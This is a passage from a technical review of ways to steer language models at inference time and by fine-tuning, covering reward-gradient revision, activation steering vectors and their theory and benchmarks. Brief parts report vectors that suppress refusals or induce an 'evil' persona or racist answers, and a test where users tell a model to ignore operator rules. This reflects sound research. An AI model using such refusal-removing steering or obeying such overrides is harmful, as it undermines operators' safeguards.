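| Harmful answers, 3B | 67.8 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 59.4 |
| Helpfulness, 8B | 8.03 | 8.67 | 7.34 | 8.75 |
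| Helpfulness, 3B | 7.66 | 8.11 | 6.89 | 8.11 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy, 8B | 44.1 | 52.5 | 49.9 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy, 3B | 39.5 | 44.2 | 30.7 | 44.6 |

SEA beat best-of-64 only on safety, and only with the smaller model, by a margin about as large as the variation between runs. It made both models less helpful than they were without steering.

Lin and Zhang attribute this to incoherent text. Changing the logits at every position often produces tokens that do not fit together, which the base model then has to repair. The quality of the final answer therefore depends on the base model again, and the losses were largest for the weaker base model. An example in Yuan and colleagues' own appendix supports this account: a rewritten answer still describes the Higgs boson as a particle "predicted but the Standard Model".

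Lin and Zhang had an interest in the outcome, although they report choosing the settings for every competing method by grid search. Their test of the smaller model used the same reward model as Yuan and colleagues' main experiments, so the choice of reward model does not explain the disagreement. The difference in base models might explain it, because instruction-tuned models already write fluent, helpful answers, which clumsy editing can more easily make worse. The choice of measure also matters, because a classifier that looks for harmful content may pass a confused answer that a helpfulness score will penalise. The fall from 66 to 5.6 per cent on AdvBench is therefore good evidence that SEA removes harmful content from a weak model's answers, but weaker evidence that it replaces them with good ones.

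### Inserting a few tokens instead

GGRO also uses the reward gradient, but only to choose occasional tokens. The base model writes until the entropy of its next-token distribution passes a threshold, which marks the end of a segment. The reward gradient then provides an estimate, for each token in the vocabulary, of how the score would change if that token stood at the start of the segment. GGRO puts the most promising token there, and the base model writes the segment again from that point. After up to eight rounds, GGRO keeps the version with the highest reward and moves on. (As in the SEA paper, a sign in the printed formula runs against the stated aim.)

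An inserted token can be one the base model would rarely choose, but the base model writes everything that follows. This is the same idea as nudging, with a gradient instead of the small tuned model. At the threshold Lin and Zhang used for safety, inserted tokens made up about 10 per cent of the text. When a higher threshold reduced this to 6 per cent, harmful answers on a sample of 100 prompts rose from 26 to 38 per cent.

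GGRO also chooses among several versions of each segment, so its results do not come from the gradient alone. When Lin and Zhang sampled the segments from the base model without the gradient, harmful answers with the larger model rose from 26 to 38 per cent, still well below the unsteered rate of 54. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the unsteered model. The gradient helped most when a forced opening had pushed the base model into bad continuations, and elsewhere most of the improvement came from selection.

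Wang and colleagues use gradients even more cautiously. Their method edits the logits of a whole draft, much as SEA does, but keeps only the next token. If this token differs from the draft's, the base model generates a new continuation from it, and the method accepts the change only if the reward improves. Between 29 and 40 per cent of these proposals failed to raise the reward. The expected failure rate for eight ordinary samples compared one after another is 66 per cent, so the gradient supplies useful candidates.

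The method improved accuracy modestly, beating best-of-8 by between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points across three models and up to four sets of mathematics problems. It needed up to 40 per cent fewer model calls than the sampling methods, where one call is either a pass over a whole text or the generation of a single token. Wang and colleagues conclude that the base model and the reward model still appear to constrain performance, particularly when computation is limited.

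### Improving a sample and choosing its mode

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs, separated from other clusters by much less likely outputs. For a harmful request, compliant answers and refusals might form two modes. A gradient gives the direction in which to improve an output locally, and following it may not lead to the better mode.

*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) analyses this problem for flow and diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images. These models turn random noise into an image over many small steps. Exact steering would add the gradient of the logarithm of the value function, which here is an average over the images that the current state might become. Practical systems estimate this average from a handful of predicted images.

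Within a single mode, guidance based on one predicted image per step pushes too hard. Suppose outputs follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and the reward is minus the squared distance from an ideal point. When λ equals σ², the tilted distribution's average is two thirds of the way to the ideal point, and its variance is a third of the original. The one-prediction shortcut moves the average 108 per cent of the way and leaves 14 per cent of the variance. Using more predictions helps very slowly, because the change they make grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of their number.

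Between modes, the shortcut can fail completely. Dandapanthula and Boffi consider two equally likely modes on either side of zero, with a reward of 0 on the correct side and −R on the other. The probabilities of ending on the correct side are

- 1/(1 + exp(−R/λ)) for the tilted distribution, which approaches one as R grows
- 1/2 for guidance, however many predictions it uses
- 1 − 2⁻ⁿ for n guided samples from which one keeps the best.

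Guidance has no effect here because the reward is flat on each side, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The all-or-nothing reward for 20 heads has the same problem. Guidance can still fail when the reward has a slope, because predictions made from a state near one mode usually stay in that mode. A distant mode then has almost no influence, even if its reward is much higher.

The researchers saw the same pattern in FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a diner with a particular word on its neon sign and used a second model to compute the reward, based on whether the word was readable. Guidance raised the reward without reliably producing the sign. Choosing the best of several samples worked substantially better, which suggests that the initial noise largely determines whether the word can appear.

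A coin-flip reward with two peaks shows how the two operations work together. Each head above ten earns 1 point, and each tail above ten earns half a point. An editor that always makes the most rewarding single flip turns a draft with at least ten heads into 20 heads, for 10 points. It turns any other draft into 20 tails and stops at 5 points, because every single flip from there lowers the reward. Editing one draft reaches the 10-point peak 59 per cent of the time, and editing four drafts and keeping the best result reaches it 97 per cent of the time.

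The theorems cover simple distributions and image-type generators, so they do not apply directly to SEA. But SEA's results also show more benefit from extra starts than from extra steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model and ten steps, going from one chain to four reduced the harmful rate from 6.7 to 4.0 per cent. With four chains, going from ten steps to 50 reduced it only to 3.9 per cent.

If editing cannot cross between modes, the number of drafts needed still follows the rule for best-of-n, about 3/p for a 95 per cent chance of success, but p is now the probability that a draft lands anywhere from which the gradient leads to the target. In the two-peak example, p is 0.59, whereas the probability of drawing 20 heads directly is one in a million. For the all-or-nothing reward, p is one in 50,000, so revision would still need about 150,000 drafts.

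## Activation steering: shifting the hidden states

Best-of-n and revision both start from drafts that the base model writes as usual. Activation steering instead changes the computation that produces each draft. The n-fold cap doesn't apply to it, because that cap comes from counting draws from a fixed distribution, and steering replaces the distribution. Its main practical limit is how strongly one can steer the model before the text deteriorates.

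### How a steering vector works

A language model turns each input token into a vector, usually of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in the vector and adds its result to it. The running total at a given layer and position is the hidden state. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state at the latest position into a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

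Steering adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the hidden state h at a chosen layer:

new h = h + α · v.

The most common way to find v is difference in means. The operator collects texts that show the wanted behaviour and texts that do not, runs both sets through the model and records the hidden states at the chosen layer. The vector v is the average hidden state for the first set minus the average for the second. Features that both sets share, such as ordinary grammar, tend to cancel. This method assumes the model represents the behaviour roughly as a direction in the space of hidden states. Other methods take the main direction of variation between contrasting pairs, or train v by gradient descent to make example responses more likely.

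Operators usually add the vector at every position as the model writes, so it acts directly on each new token. It also acts indirectly, because attention lets each position draw on the states of earlier ones, which the vector has already changed. The steered tokens also become part of the text that the model continues.

### A constant push on the coin

The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, write the steered next-token probabilities as

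softmax(W(h + u) + b),

where u is the added vector, W is the final matrix and b is a fixed offset. Adding u shifts the logits by W · u, which multiplies each token's probability by the exponential of its own shift before rescaling.

In the coin-flip example, suppose the vector raises the logit for heads by 6 relative to tails. Each flip then lands heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.75 per cent, and the run of 20 heads appears in 95 per cent of attempts. The KL divergence from the base model is 13.5 nats. A shift of 4 produces the run 70 per cent of the time, the same rate as the guide that counted heads, because that guide gave heads the same advantage at every step.

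A constant shift is the same at every position, so it cannot produce a prescribed irregular sequence. If the target is one particular arrangement of ten heads and ten tails, favouring heads helps at ten positions and hurts at the other ten, so the best shift is zero and the target's probability stays at one in 1,048,576. For a particular arrangement of 13 heads and seven tails, the best constant shift makes the target only 2.5 times as likely.

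Entesari and colleagues use a separate vector for each position, which would make any single sequence reachable. But they note that such vectors generally still cannot produce the tilted distribution. Suppose a run of 20 heads and a run of 20 tails earn equally high rewards. A strongly tilted model would produce each run about half of the time. Vectors fixed in advance cannot depend on how the first flip landed, so in this example making one run likely makes the other rare.

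Real networks are less restricted than the coin. When the operator adds a vector at a middle layer, the later layers combine it with the text so far, so the same vector can favour different tokens at different positions. A vector that makes a model write French, for instance, has to promote a different word at almost every step.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, saw signs of this in Llama-3.2-3B. They compared how steering changes the hidden states with how a prompt asking for the same behaviour changes them. The prompt changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. At the layer where they added a constant vector, its effect resembled the prompt's less than no steering did. In later layers it resembled the prompt's effect more than no steering did, which suggests that the network had redistributed the vector's effect to more suitable positions.

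### States that no prompt produces

Prompts and steering vectors both change a model's hidden states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under its assumptions, steering almost surely produces a state that no prompt could produce. "Non-surjective" means that prompts cannot reach every possible hidden state.

The underlying idea is a counting argument. Prompts are finite strings from a finite vocabulary, so one could in principle list them all, and each prompt gives one hidden state at a given layer and position. The space of possible hidden states is continuous, so the states on this list take up none of its volume. Shifting one of them by a randomly chosen vector therefore has zero probability of landing exactly on another.

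Real steering vectors, however, are not random. A difference-in-means vector is computed from the model's own states, so we must rule out the possibility that a steered state systematically coincides with some prompt's natural state. The squared distance between the two states is a function of the model's weights. If the network uses smooth activation functions, such as tanh or GELU, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, so we only need to construct one setting of the weights at which the two states differ. Randomly initialised weights then avoid the coincidence with probability one, for every pair of prompts at once, because there are only countably many pairs.

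Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models using a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that different prompts almost surely lead to different hidden states, and that this remains true after a finite number of training steps. The theorem for difference in means also requires at least two texts in each contrasting set. Another theorem covers a vector chosen to make one steered state match a prompt's state. Even with such a vector, the states at the next position almost surely differ.

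The researchers tested the result on three instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and about 1 billion parameters, using one vector that suppresses refusals and one that produces an "evil" persona. They applied an algorithm called SipIt, which recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position until one matches. In all three models, SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered states but failed at the first token every time with steered states. When the researchers took the closest token at each position instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

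SipIt only searches prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also put up to 64 worked examples of steered answers before the question. As they added examples, the hidden states moved further from the steered ones, although with 32 or 64 examples the model often stopped refusing. The prompt therefore produced similar behaviour through different hidden states.

The theorem concerns hidden states, and it implies little about text because many different states can lead to the same words. Mishra and colleagues at one point describe their result as meaning that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but the theorem does not establish that. Suppose a steering vector gives the coin a logit shift of 6 and the nearest prompt gives it 5.99. The states differ, but the run of 20 heads appears 95.2 per cent of the time with the steering vector and 95.1 per cent with the prompt.

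The theorem also holds at any non-zero strength. A steering vector a billionth of its usual length would still move the model to a state that no prompt produces, without noticeably changing the output. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close prompts can come to steered states. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. However, Mishra and colleagues' experimental findings held in a model whose weights they had rounded to four bits.

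Steering can produce hidden states very close to those a prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte trained vectors at every layer to imitate a prompt's hidden states. When they steered Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy, the steered states from the tenth layer onwards were closer to the prompt's states than were the states produced by other prompts with equivalent instructions.

If steering makes a model misbehave, this does not prove that a user who can only type text could make it do the same, though the theorem does not rule that out.

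### Gain and harm as the push grows

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analysed what happens as strength increases. They studied representation engineering, which extracts directions from contrasting examples as described above. They score behaviour from −1, when every answer is of the unwanted kind, to +1, when every answer is of the wanted kind. If the score without steering is B₀, then at strength r the score B satisfies

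B ≥ tanh(Δλ · r + artanh B₀).

Here Δ measures how cleanly the steering separates wanted from unwanted answers in the last layer, and λ converts the steering strength into the size of the change there. Tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to +1, so the guaranteed gain is roughly linear in the middle and levels off near the top. For a fair coin flip, with heads scored +1 and tails −1, shifting the logit of heads by δ gives an average score of exactly tanh(δ/2). The theorem assumes the steering's effect on the last layer separates the two kinds of answer linearly.

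The second theorem concerns the probability of answering an unrelated question correctly, and assumes that steering changes the logits of right and wrong answers at random. A small random change is as likely to help as to hurt, so to a first approximation the effects cancel. They don't cancel completely because softmax exponentiates the logits. If the gap between a wrong answer's logit and the right one's changes by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right one's grows on average by a factor of about 1 + s²/2. Since s is proportional to the steering strength r, the harm grows as r². Halving a small strength therefore halves the gain but reduces the harm by three quarters.

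These formulas also indicate how strong the steering must be to produce a rare behaviour. The guaranteed minimum log-odds of the wanted behaviour rise by 2Δλ for each unit of strength. With Δλ = 1, a behaviour that the base model shows once in 100 answers needs a strength of 2.3 to reach a probability of one half, and one that it shows once in a million needs 6.9. The rarer behaviour therefore needs three times the strength, whereas best-of-n would need 10,000 times as many draws. But if the quadratic law still holds at that strength, the harm is nine times as large.

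However, the bound on correct answers is loose. For a question that the model answers correctly 80 per cent of the time, and with typical constants from the paper, the bound stays above 80 per cent until the vector's strength reaches about 3.1. The bound alone therefore does not establish that weaker vectors do any harm.

Wolf and colleagues tested for the harm from steering in Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. They steered the pre-trained version away from harmful and racist answers and the chat version towards them. In each case, a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behaviour score. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the probability of the correct answer was highest near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve, with a fairly small loss at 2.5. The curves had the shapes the theory predicted, but their scale matched less well. Fitting the behaviour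 curves gave a Δλ between 0.5 and 3, whereas measuring it directly in the last layer gave 0.1 to 0.4.

### What happens outside the small-strength range

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the steering strength over a wider range on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question, they wrote one answer that showed the target concept and one that showed its opposite. They defined preference as the log-odds of the first answer against the second, and utility as the log-odds that the model would give either answer rather than something else. Preference rose linearly at small strengths, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength increased in either direction.

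Their explanation is that ordinary text produces hidden states near a limited region, and the later layers have learned to process only states like these. A small shift keeps the state near this region, but a large one moves it too far away for the later layers to process reliably. This explanation depends on how far a steered state is from natural ones, whereas the theorem of Mishra and colleagues depends only on whether it exactly matches one. Curves based on the explanation fit the measurements well, although they use steering strength as a proxy for distance from the region.

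Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, ran the largest of these sweeps. They generated 1.42 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, combining 150 concepts, 50 prompts and two ways of computing the vector. They computed it either as the difference in means between the two sets or from a linear classifier trained to tell them apart. A language model then labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, over-steered if the response no longer answered the prompt coherently, and successful otherwise. In one over-steered example, a model steered to use emojis while explaining machine learning wrote a long string of emojis.

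As strength increased, under-steering became steadily rarer and over-steering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell. Averaged over all strengths, the success rate was between 11 and 23 per cent, depending on the model and method. These averages include many settings that were too weak or too strong, so they understate what a tuned vector can do, but they show that the useful range is often narrow. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from showing no effect to writing nonsense, and the right strength for one concept was often wrong for another.

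Surface features such as emojis or capital letters were harder to steer than discourse-level behaviours such as asking a clarifying question or including a warning. Success rates were 7 to 15 per cent for the surface features and 13 to 30 per cent for the discourse-level behaviours. This agrees with the coin-flip example, where a constant push gave poor control over which token appears at which position.

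For some behaviours, there may be no useful steering strength. In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce toxicity, angry language and sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using four data sets. They looked for a strength that reduced the behaviour by at least 0.02 while keeping normalised perplexity at 1.5 or below. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and high values usually indicate broken prose. Their method, which steers several layers in coordinated directions, met both conditions in all eight combinations of model and data set. The seven other methods that alter hidden states each did so in one to six combinations, and prompting did so in four.

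For sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B, only the paper's own method passed the test, with a reduction of 0.057. The test is fairly generous, since 0.02 is a small change and low perplexity does not guarantee good text. Repetitive text is also easy to predict.

An operator who deploys steering cannot inspect the results for each prompt and adjust the strength to suit. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore chose one strength per method on separate data and kept it fixed. On a multiple-choice test of hallucination, a difference-in-means vector raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 58 to 84 per cent, but left the 13-billion-parameter version at 58 per cent. A vector based on principal components, the main directions of variation, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28 per cent.

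The gains also depended on the prompt's wording. Adding a role instruction lowered the smaller model's score on a related measure from 0.78 to 0.67; the unsteered model scored 0.59 on the original prompts. Several of the methods also reduced accuracy on unrelated tests of reading and knowledge, and the losses were larger and more consistent with the principal-component vectors than with difference in means.

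### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison. It used 500 concepts for each of four settings, which were two layers in each of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. For each concept, the trained methods had 72 example responses that contained it, and some also used 72 that did not.

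A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. For each steering method and concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths using five instructions, then measured the score on five others.

Prompting averaged 0.894 over the four settings, and difference in means averaged 0.239. The table gives scores at layer 20 of each model. The last two rows come from later work by Wu, Yu and colleagues (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025) and by Heyman and Vandeputte.

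| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning hidden-state edits (LoReFT) | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Trained steering vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Vector trained on preferences (RePS) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
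| Token-specific steering at all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks hidden states into many directions, each of which ideally stands for one concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated how well these directions work for steering. When they used labelled data to choose the directions and tuned the strength of each one, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. They add that the comparison favours prompting because developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

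The fine-tuning scores also require caution, because each fine-tuned model had only 72 positive examples and the researchers ran full fine-tuning for just 20 concepts, on the smaller model. The benchmark therefore compares methods when data are scarce and does not measure how well fine-tuning can perform with more.

How well a preference-trained steering vector works can depend heavily on its training objective. Wu, Yu and colleagues point out that steering often aims for text that is very unlikely under the base model, such as an answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. An earlier objective, BiPO, compares the steered model with the base model, which favors vectors that keep the two close. RePS drops the comparison and gives the wanted response more weight when the base model assigns it a low probability. At layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model, a vector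 trained with BiPO scored 0.217 and one trained with RePS scored 0.892.

Prompting still outperformed steering on larger models. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, RePS scored 1.269 and prompting 1.547. Steering did better than prompting when users tried to override the operator's instructions. The researchers tested 20 rules about what the model should avoid, with users telling it to ignore them. On the same model, suppression with a steering vector scored 0.734, while instructions in the prompt scored 0.275 or 0.135, depending on where they were placed.

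Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which they trained to imitate a prompt's hidden states, was the first in this table to outperform prompting. It varies the steering strength at each token according to the hidden state there. It beat prompting by expressing the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model its answers became noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

Letting the steering strength vary from token to token mattered most for formatting instructions, such as writing a given number of sections. With steering at one layer and no instruction in the prompt, a constant vector left Gemma-2-2B's compliance at 10.7 per cent, about the same as with no steering. Token-specific steering reached 54.9 per cent, and an ordinary prompt reached 66.8 per cent. The researchers fixed the overall strength at 1 in this test, so a tuned constant vector might have done better. Combining token-specific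 steering with the prompt raised compliance to 83.2 per cent, with some loss of coherence.

The ranking also depends on the task. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) introduced a vector that scored 48 to 70 per cent higher on AxBench than the strongest other activation-steering method in its comparison. Prompting still scored highest on AxBench, but the vector beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion with all three models. Prompting may lead on AxBench partly because the benchmark's concepts are mostly topics, which are easy to ask for in words.

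An AxBench score also leaves out much of the damage steering can do. The benchmark checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) points out. A steered model could score well despite losing knowledge or reasoning ability. Tests by Wolf and colleagues and by Ding and colleagues found such losses in some steered models.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

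Finding the right strength normally means generating and judging complete responses at many settings. Fan and colleagues tested whether they could predict the outcome from the first few tokens. Their predictor, SteerBoost, generates up to six tokens with steering, then runs the same tokens through the model without it. Because the text is identical, any difference between the two sets of hidden states comes from the steering vector. SteerBoost measures these differences at several positions and at layers up to 15 beyond the intervention, then passes them to a set of decision trees.

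The trees predict one of three outcomes, which are under-steering, success and over-steering. Fan and colleagues report macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives the three outcomes equal weight. A perfect predictor scores 1, and random guessing scores about a third. For difference-in-means vectors, SteerBoost scored about 0.80 on concepts from its training data and 0.72 on new ones. It detected over-steering most reliably.

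The result suggests that whether a steered response succeeds is largely determined early, before a reader would notice anything wrong. Finding a good strength also takes much less computation, because an operator can abandon a bad setting after a few tokens. Fan and colleagues report nearly optimal steering with a small fraction of the usual decoding computation. The predictor does not widen the range of strengths that work, so if no strength works for a given concept and prompt, it only shortens the search.

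## Fine-tuning on examples: what changing the weights adds

A constant steering vector adds the same shift at every token, and for some behaviours no steering strength produces good text. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so its effect can vary with the input. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the responses the model should give. Training raises the probability of those responses. They can come from people, another model or the same model under a different prompt, even if the base model would never have sampled them.

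### How training reaches a rare response

Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises cross-entropy, the same loss as pre-training, over the tokens of the supplied responses. At each position, a training step raises the supplied token's logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, and lowers the other tokens' logits in proportion to their own probabilities. A supplied token with a probability of one in a million therefore gets almost the largest possible increase. Training computes these changes from the supplied text, without sampling from the model.

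Suppose the coin-flip model has one adjustable number for each of its 20 positions, the logit of heads relative to tails, and all 20 start at zero. The training set is a single target sequence, an irregular arrangement of ten heads and ten tails. With a learning rate of 1, each step moves the logit at every position towards the target flip by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that flip. The model produces the target half of the time after 30 repetitions and 95 per cent of the time after about 390, whichever sequence is the target. Best-of-n needs about 3.1 million draws for a 95 per cent chance of producing the target, and a constant steering shift does not help.

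The demonstration supplies the missing information, all 20 bits needed to pick out one of 1,048,576 sequences. A checker's verdict on a random draft is almost always no, so each verdict conveys only about 0.00002 bits on average. A million verdicts add up to about 20 bits, which is why sampling against a checker takes about a million attempts.

### The same data in a prompt or a guide

That comparison favours fine-tuning because it gives the two methods different data. Someone who has the demonstration can also use it as an exact guide and get the target on the first attempt without any training. They could instead put the sequence in the prompt and ask the model to copy it. This works with most language models, but not with the coin, because its flips don't depend on the prompt.

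Fine-tuning also has a smaller advantage in experiments that give the methods similar data. In AxBench, full fine-tuning on 72 examples of each concept beat a trained steering vector but scored slightly below a prompt that asked for the concept. Proxy-tuning recovered most of the benefit of tuning a large model by using a small tuned model as the guide.

Fine-tuning can use far more text than fits in a prompt, and the finished model needs neither the examples nor a guide when it runs. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) judge that prompting needs few resources but is sensitive to wording. Full fine-tuning is more reliable on its target task, but it takes more data and computation and can damage other abilities. It is also hard to undo, whereas an operator can remove a steering vector at any time.

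### Fine-tuning against best-of-n on bit strings

*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn* (Somerstep, Raman and colleagues, 2025) theoretically compares fine-tuning with best-of-n on the task of writing a string of T bits. A target rule determines each next bit from the prompt and the bits so far, so every prompt has one correct string. Fine-tuning uses n demonstrations to pick the rule with the fewest next-bit errors from a class of candidates. Best-of-n uses n responses from the base model, each marked right or wrong, to pick the candidate rule that best predicts the marks. It then uses that rule to choose among new samples.

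The task can be graded on the whole string or only on the last bit, as a math test might be graded only on the final answer. The table shows how the number of training samples needed for a given success rate grows with T.

| Setting | Fine-tuning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| Target in the class, exact demonstrations, whole string graded | log T | log T |
| Target in the class, exact demonstrations, last bit graded | log T | T |
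| Target outside the class, last bit graded | may never succeed | success limited by the best available scorer |
| Target in a finite class, varied demonstrations, last bit graded | at least T in the worst case | no dependence on T |

When the class contains the target, fine-tuning on exact demonstrations fails at a rate of at most about d · log T / n, where d measures how flexible the class is. Best-of-n has a similar dependence on T if the marks cover the whole string, because a mark of "right" then confirms every bit. If the marks cover only the last bit, the intermediate bits go unchecked, and after T steps even a simple next-bit rule can relate the prompt to the last bit in a very complicated way. Somerstep and colleagues prove that linear growth in T is then unavoidable in the worst case, however many samples best-of-n draws when it runs. For T = 1,000, T is about 145 times log T.

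The bounds for best-of-n also contain a factor of about 1/α, where α is the lowest probability, over all prompts, that the base model answers correctly. This factor is about a million for the run of 20 heads. The bound for fine-tuning does not contain α, because the demonstrations don't come from the base model.

Fine-tuning can fail completely when no rule in the class matches the target. Suppose the target is two heads, the task grades only the second flip, and the class contains two rules. Both write tails first, but one then writes the opposite of the previous flip and the other repeats it. During training, the model predicts each flip from the correct earlier flips, a practice called teacher forcing. Given a first flip of heads, the repeating rule correctly predicts heads, so training selects it. When it runs by itself, it writes two tails and fails, whereas the alternating rule would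 have written tails, then heads, and passed.

Best-of-n avoids this problem because it trains its scorer on complete responses from the base model. Its guarantee depends on κ, the error rate of the best available scorer on the base model's samples. If α is one half and κ is 1 per cent, the guaranteed success rate approaches 92 per cent as the training set grows. When α is small, the guarantee disappears once κ is about as large as α. For the run of 20 heads, the guarantee requires a scorer that errs less than about once in a million samples.

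The last row of the table covers demonstrations that reach the right answer by different routes. Training counts errors at every bit equally, so variation in the ungraded bits can hide the difference between a good rule and a bad one. With fewer than T · log|F|/2 demonstrations, where |F| is the number of rules in the class, fine-tuning on some problems has at least a one-in-four chance of getting only half of the answers right. (An informal version of the theorem has |F| in place of log|F|.) Fine-tuning eventually succeeds with more data, but best-of-n succeeds faster if α is not too small.

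Somerstep and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the model class can represent the target and best-of-n when it cannot. Their comparison treats one demonstration and one graded sample as equal, although a correct solution to a hard problem is usually harder to obtain than a grade for an existing attempt. They started from a 2021 experiment by Cobbe and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, in which choosing among samples with a trained verifier overtook fine-tuning as the number of training problems grew. The verifier in that experiment chose among samples from a model that had already been fine-tuned briefly, which raises α.

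### Steering as a change of weights

Steering overlaps with fine-tuning more than best-of-n does. A linear layer turns a hidden state h into Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Adding a steering vector v to the result gives Wh + (b + v), so an operator could add v to the bias and get exactly the same outputs. Changing W by ΔW instead adds ΔW · h, which depends on the current hidden state.

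Suppose one entry of the coin model's hidden state is +1 after heads and −1 after tails. A weight of −6 from this entry to the logit for heads makes the model alternate. If the first flip is fair, the model has a 48 per cent chance of writing heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for all 20 flips. A constant vector cannot favour that sequence, because it contains ten heads and ten tails.

In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out where in the network to steer to come closest to fine-tuning. Each layer, or block, has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A skip connection carries the incoming hidden state past both parts and adds it to their output.

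For small changes, steering the MLP's input has the same form of effect as changing the MLP's first two weight matrices. It can't reproduce the effect of changing the last matrix, but steering the MLP's output can. However, the MLP's output accounts for only 40 to 70 per cent of the size of the whole block's output, so steering there still misses much of what fine-tuning changes in attention. The best place to steer is after the complete block, where the vector acts on everything the next layer receives.

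Adila and colleagues tested this position on six sets of reasoning and long-context questions, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained adapters and fully fine-tuned models on the same tasks. An adapter that computed its shift from the current hidden state came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training at most 0.04 per cent as many parameters. Fixed vectors trailed full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 4.7 points on average. Their largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen3-4B on ListOps, a test of long nested calculations. The input-dependent adapter trailed by 3.1 points on the same test.

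The fixed vectors did well partly because Adila and colleagues trained them on the task and placed one at every layer, whereas operators usually compute a steering vector as a difference in means and add it at one layer. The input-dependent adapter performed almost the same as fine-tuning, but it is a small trained network inside the model, so this result is little evidence of what steering can do without training.

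Even in theory, neither method can do everything the other can. Changing the MLP's weights does not affect the state on the skip connection, while steering after the block transforms that state and the MLP's output together. Adila and colleagues therefore trained both kinds of change at once, constraining them to separate directions so that they would not learn the same thing. The combination was best or joint best in five of nine comparisons.

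### Turning a trained adapter into a vector

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, derive a steering vector from a weight change that already works. They fine-tune a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the frozen weights, and multiply it by a strength s. At s = 0 the model is unchanged, and at s = 1 the adapter acts in full. The derivative of the hidden state with respect to s, taken at s = 0, gives the direction in which the adapter first moves that state. This direction varies with the input, so they average it over many prompts to get a fixed vector.

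This procedure introduces two errors. One comes from replacing a curve with a straight line. For a single behaviour, the error r in the hidden state satisfies

‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ · K · s²,

where K adds up, over the entries of the hidden state, the largest second derivative with respect to s between zero and the chosen strength. Halving the strength halves the intended shift but cuts this bound to a quarter.

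The other error comes from averaging the input-dependent directions into one fixed vector. Kunda and colleagues prove that the mean squared difference between that vector and the directions is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs to the layer and Q limits how fast the direction changes with the input. In the alternating coin example, the weight change shifts the logit for heads by −6 after heads and by +6 after tails. Both shifts are exactly proportional to s, so the straight-line error is zero. But the shifts average to zero, so the fixed vector has no effect.

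In the experiments, three models learned to answer with elaborate analogies, in bullet points or in archaic language. GPT-5.5 wrote about 10,000 training conversations for each style. A classifier checked whether the outputs showed the requested styles, alone and in combination. The table gives the average success rate in per cent. The first two rows use HeRD-Merging, which combines the adapters and keeps the second derivatives small.

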